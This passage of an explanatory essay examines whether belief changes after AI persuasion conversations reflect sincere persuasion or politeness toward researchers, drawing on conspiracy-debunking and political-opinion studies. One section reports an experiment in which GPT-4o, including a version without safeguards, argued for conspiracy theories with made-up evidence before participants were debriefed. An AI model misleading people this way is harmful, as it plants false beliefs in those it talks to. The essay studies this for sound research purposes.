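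"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" tested how much participants change their behaviour when told what the researchers expect or want. It used 11 standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger, and around 19,000 participants. In the weak version, the researchers told one group that they expected participants to do more of something than usual, and told another group that they expected less. The two groups' averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations on a typical task. In the strong version, the researchers said that doing more, or less, would be a favour to them, and the gap was around 0.6 standard deviations.

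Ruth's experiment shows how to turn such limits into a range for a treatment effect. The average post-test score was 60 after the persuasive conversation and 51 after the control conversation, an effect of nine points. The standard deviation was 25, so a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is about three points. Suppose that pushing people up or down moves each group's average by 1.5 points in that direction.

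| | Pushed down | No push | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 58.5 | 60 | 61.5 |
| Control conversation | 49.5 | 51 | 52.5 |

The smallest effect compatible with these limits is 58.5 − 52.5 = 6 points, and the largest is 61.5 − 49.5 = 12. The strong push would put each group's limits about 15 points apart, and the effect could then be anywhere from −6 to 24, which leaves even its direction uncertain. How useful the limits are therefore depends on how much pressure an AI conversation creates. A model that argues at length gives a clearer signal than a remark about what researchers expect, but it never asks participants to do the researchers a favour.

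Researchers could test whether their apparent wishes affect participants' answers by keeping the AI the same and varying only what they say they expect. Before the conversation, half the participants would read that most people change their minds, and the other half that most people stick to their view. If the two halves then gave nearly the same answers, the researchers' apparent wishes probably had little effect on them. With a pre-test that correlates at 0.8 with the post-test, about 390 people in each half would be enough to detect a three-point gap.

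### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Two conditions in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* came close to this test. In one, participants read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their theory wasn't true. In the other, they read that they would be debating the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. In both, the model had the same instructions as in the baseline. The table also includes two conditions that changed the model's instructions but not what participants read.

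| Condition | Participants | Fall in belief, in points | Difference from baseline, adjusted for the pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 333 | 10.9 (8.65 to 13.11) | – |
| Participants know the AI's aim | 132 | 9.10 (5.74 to 12.45) | −1.79 (−6.11 to 2.48) |
| Debate | 131 | 11.85 (8.02 to 15.69) | 0.65 (−3.62 to 4.86) |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.62 (7.92 to 15.32) | 0.55 (−3.73 to 4.88) |
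| Model persuades without evidence or argument | 129 | 3.81 (1.36 to 6.27) | −7.17 (−11.39 to −2.83) |

Disclosure could change compliance in either direction. Obliging participants learn which answer would count as a success, while people who dislike being manipulated get a warning and time to remember their best objections before the model starts. If some people comply more and others resist more, the average can stay the same even though disclosure affected nearly everyone.

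Participants may also have learned little from the disclosure. In the baseline, the AI's first message already made its aim to persuade obvious, so both groups knew it by the time they gave their second rating. Costello and colleagues designed the disclosure condition to test whether the AI has to seem neutral, but participants who read that the AI would try to persuade them also read, in the next sentence, that it was "neutral and non-judgmental".

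The debate condition is a better test of whether people lowered their ratings out of politeness, because disagreeing in a debate is expected and isn't rude. If politeness had been the main reason, calling the exchange a debate should have made the drop smaller, but the drop was slightly larger.

Neither comparison rules out modest compliance. The interval for disclosure includes a loss of up to 56% of the baseline effect, and the interval for the debate includes a loss of up to a third.

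#### Pressure without evidence

The condition without evidence is more useful here than its role in the original study suggests. The model still told participants that it thought their theory was false, and participants read the same introduction as in the baseline. According to automated ratings, it built as much rapport as the baseline model. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11, a fairly direct form of emotional pressure.

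Belief fell by only 3.81 points. The control group in the second experiment fell by 1.4 points without any pressure, so the model accounts for about 2.4 points. Subtracting the same 1.4 points from the baseline's fall leaves about 9.5. If compliance depends only on a friendly AI making its wishes clear, it accounts for at most about a quarter of the effect, or about half at the upper end of the interval. Some of the 2.4 points may be real persuasion.

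The condition in which the model only informed people also supports this. That model scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than the baseline, yet belief fell by about as much.

A sceptic can still reply that evidence itself puts pressure on people to change their answers. Owen may find it easy to ignore a bare statement of disagreement from the model, but awkward to leave his slider at 80 after failing to answer three good points about the Apollo flag. If he lowered it for that reason, he would be conceding the argument without giving up the belief. No comparison between versions of the conversation can rule this out, because the evidence that should change his mind also makes it embarrassing to keep the same answer.

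### Asking again after the conversation is over

Embarrassment and politeness should fade once the chat window closes, so researchers can learn something by waiting.

#### The conspiracy dialogues

Costello and colleagues contacted participants in their January 2024 experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief had hardly moved since the immediate post-test. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31). At 10 days, the paper reports a change of 0.63 points with an interval from −2.72 to 1.46. The middle of that interval is −0.63, so the estimate is probably missing a minus sign. Whichever sign is correct, the interval excludes a change of more than about three points.

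These estimates are from before the authors corrected their data. The corrected archive keeps the original rules for whom to include in the follow-up analysis, and its summary still states that the effect remained after two months.

Missing participants are the main weakness. The paper reports that 14% did not complete the follow-up, but *Just the Facts* reports that over a fifth missed the survey about twelve days after the same experiment. The figures may count different things, such as people who missed one survey and people who missed both.

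The main analysis used a mixed-effects model, which includes every rating a person gave, even if later ones are missing. It works well if the people who left changed in the same way as similar people who stayed. To check how much this assumption mattered, Costello and colleagues made the fairly pessimistic assumption that everyone missing had gone back to their first rating. The treatment effect was still large at 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), about three-quarters of the original immediate effect of 16.8.

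#### The political conversations

Effects on policy opinions faded more. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *Levers* that about two-fifths of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. GPT-4o's advantage over a written message implies an immediate effect of about ten points, so roughly four points remained.

A percentage like this also depends on who returns for the follow-up survey. If people who enjoyed the conversation and kept their new opinion are more willing to return, the share that remains will look too high. Filling in the missing answers with people's first ratings, as in the conspiracy study, would show how much the result depends on those missing answers.

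#### What lasting and fading effects can show

A lasting change in a rating is good evidence against compliance that ends with the conversation. If Owen had lowered his rating by 20 points only out of courtesy to the AI, he would have had little reason to give the same lower rating two months later, when he was no longer talking to it.

But in the follow-up, the same researchers showed participants the same sentence. Owen may remember telling them that he had become less sure, and give a similar answer to be consistent. He probably won't remember the exact number, but remembering the gist would be enough. A polite concession could also turn into a belief if Owen comes to think of himself as someone who has doubts about the moon landings.

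A change in belief that later fades may still have been real. Ruth may have sincerely supported a lower speed limit for a fortnight, then forgotten the figures from other towns and heard her neighbours complain about the idea. In that case, her post-test answer was accurate about what she thought that day.

One follow-up can't tell forgetting from compliance. Suppose 40% of an effect remains after 30 days. Perhaps 60% of it was politeness that vanished immediately and the rest was a lasting change. Or perhaps all of it was sincere, and people lost it at a steady rate. The share that remains at other times would be very different:

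| | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness vanishes at once, the rest lasts | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All sincere, with steady forgetting | 97% | 40% | 16% |

A follow-up the next day would therefore be the most informative, although researchers usually wait longer because they want to know how durable the effect is. The ten-day result for conspiracy beliefs is close to such a test. If participants had reported lower belief out of a politeness that ended with the chat, their ratings should have risen again by about the same amount by then.

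### A third rating after the debriefing

When Costello and colleagues had models argue for conspiracy theories, they couldn't let participants leave with a false belief. After the second rating, they told participants that the model had misled them. Another copy of the model then corrected the false claims the first had made, and participants rated the theory a third time. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version.

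| Change in belief, in points | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From there to the rating after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| After the correction, compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| For comparison: after a model argued only against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third because the estimates come from different calculations.)

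One participant, who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, gave a rating of 49 before the conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction.

The ratings are good evidence that the harm is reversible, which is what the researchers needed to know. They are much weaker evidence about whether participants' answers were sincere. A participant who believed the false evidence should lower her rating when she learns that the model made it up, but so should one who had only been agreeing with the AI, because the AI is now arguing the other way. The debriefing also makes the researchers' own view explicit for the first time, so participants are probably under more pressure when they give the third rating than when they gave the first two.

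The last row of the table is weak evidence against the idea that people simply agree with whoever spoke last. If they did, those who heard the correction should have ended about as low as those who heard only the case against the theory. Relative to where each group started, the corrected group ended about six points higher than the other in the first experiment and ten points higher in the second. The first conversation may have left some real belief behind. But the gap could also be because the correction had a narrower aim, or because people who have just learned that an AI lied to them may not trust the next one.

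In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also took a third rating from people whose model had argued against the theory, and the effect of debunking remained after the corrections. Anyone who had agreed with the model only out of politeness could have used a correction of its false claims as a reason to reverse their rating, but on average people didn't. This is only modest evidence that the second ratings were sincere, because most of these people's conversations had less to correct.

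### Questions that are harder to answer politely

A participant can adjust her second answer to please researchers only if she knows which answer they want and that the second question belongs to the same study. Researchers can make both facts harder to work out.

#### Hiding the link between the surveys

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla disguised the follow-up in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), a study of doorstep conversations in Miami. They recruited voters to what looked like a general series of opinion surveys. Canvassers then visited 501 of them, apparently for unrelated reasons, and talked about either transgender people or recycling. Voters who had talked about transgender people still reported more favourable attitudes toward them three months later, in surveys that didn't mention the visit. Because the surveys seemed unconnected to the visit, these voters had no obvious reason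 to give answers that would please the canvasser.

An AI experiment could copy this by inviting people to the follow-up under a different study name and asking about speed limits among thirty other subjects. But researchers usually debrief participants at the end of the first session, and once Ruth has read that the study was about AI persuasion, she may recognise the question later. Researchers would have to postpone the debriefing, which is hard to justify if the model told her anything false. In the conspiracy experiments, the personal statement would also reveal the link to the first session, because Owen will recognise a summary of his own words. A fixed statement about the moon landings, placed among many others, would be less conspicuous.

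#### Beliefs that nobody discussed

In the January 2024 experiment, belief also fell in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered, and the drop lasted. Two months later, average belief across the questionnaire was still 2.46 points below its starting level in the debunking group (1.49 to 3.44). For theories that participants had believed at first, the gap between the debunking and control groups was about 6.1 points immediately after the conversation and 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4) at two months. These figures are also from before the correction.

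A wish to please could explain the immediate fall in ratings. For it to explain the later fall, people would have had to keep lowering their ratings for two months, on theories that no AI had argued with them about. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found in 2026 that arguing for one theory raised people's belief in others, and arguing against it lowered that belief.

Researchers could also ask about an event that happened after the conversation, since participants would have no earlier answer to repeat. One project tested a debunking chatbot on conspiracy theories that were only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports the first experiment, which included 789 Americans and followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. A second experiment, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September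 2025, brought the total to 1,514 people. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* says the research suggests that one conversation may make people less susceptible to theories about later events, which politeness would not explain well if the finding holds up.

In the same project, another group received a sheet of 15 facts about the event instead of having a conversation. Readers of a fact sheet can guess what the researchers think, but they have no partner whose feelings they might want to spare, so comparing the groups can help separate the two motives.

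#### Asking people to explain themselves

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. These answers show that people had followed the argument, but they can't show much more, because the question was worded as if something had persuaded them. Someone who had lowered their rating out of courtesy could still name a fact the AI had given them.

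Some participants' comments did not match the change in their rating. Among people whose rating had stayed the same or risen, 11.2% still said something positive about the AI's comments, so at least some participants can be polite to the AI without lowering their rating. Among those whose rating had fallen, 15.1% included a criticism. This share was 22% for people whose rating fell by 20 points or less, but only 6% for those whose rating fell further. People who made small changes would probably not criticize the AI so often if those changes were mostly politeness.

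A better question would ask everyone, including the control group, to write what they now think happened and why, without mentioning the AI. Coders who don't know which conversation each person had could then judge how strongly the text supports the theory. Owen can move a slider to 60 in a second, but if he is still at 80, writing a paragraph that sounds like someone at 60 would take more effort than most people are likely to make just to be agreeable.
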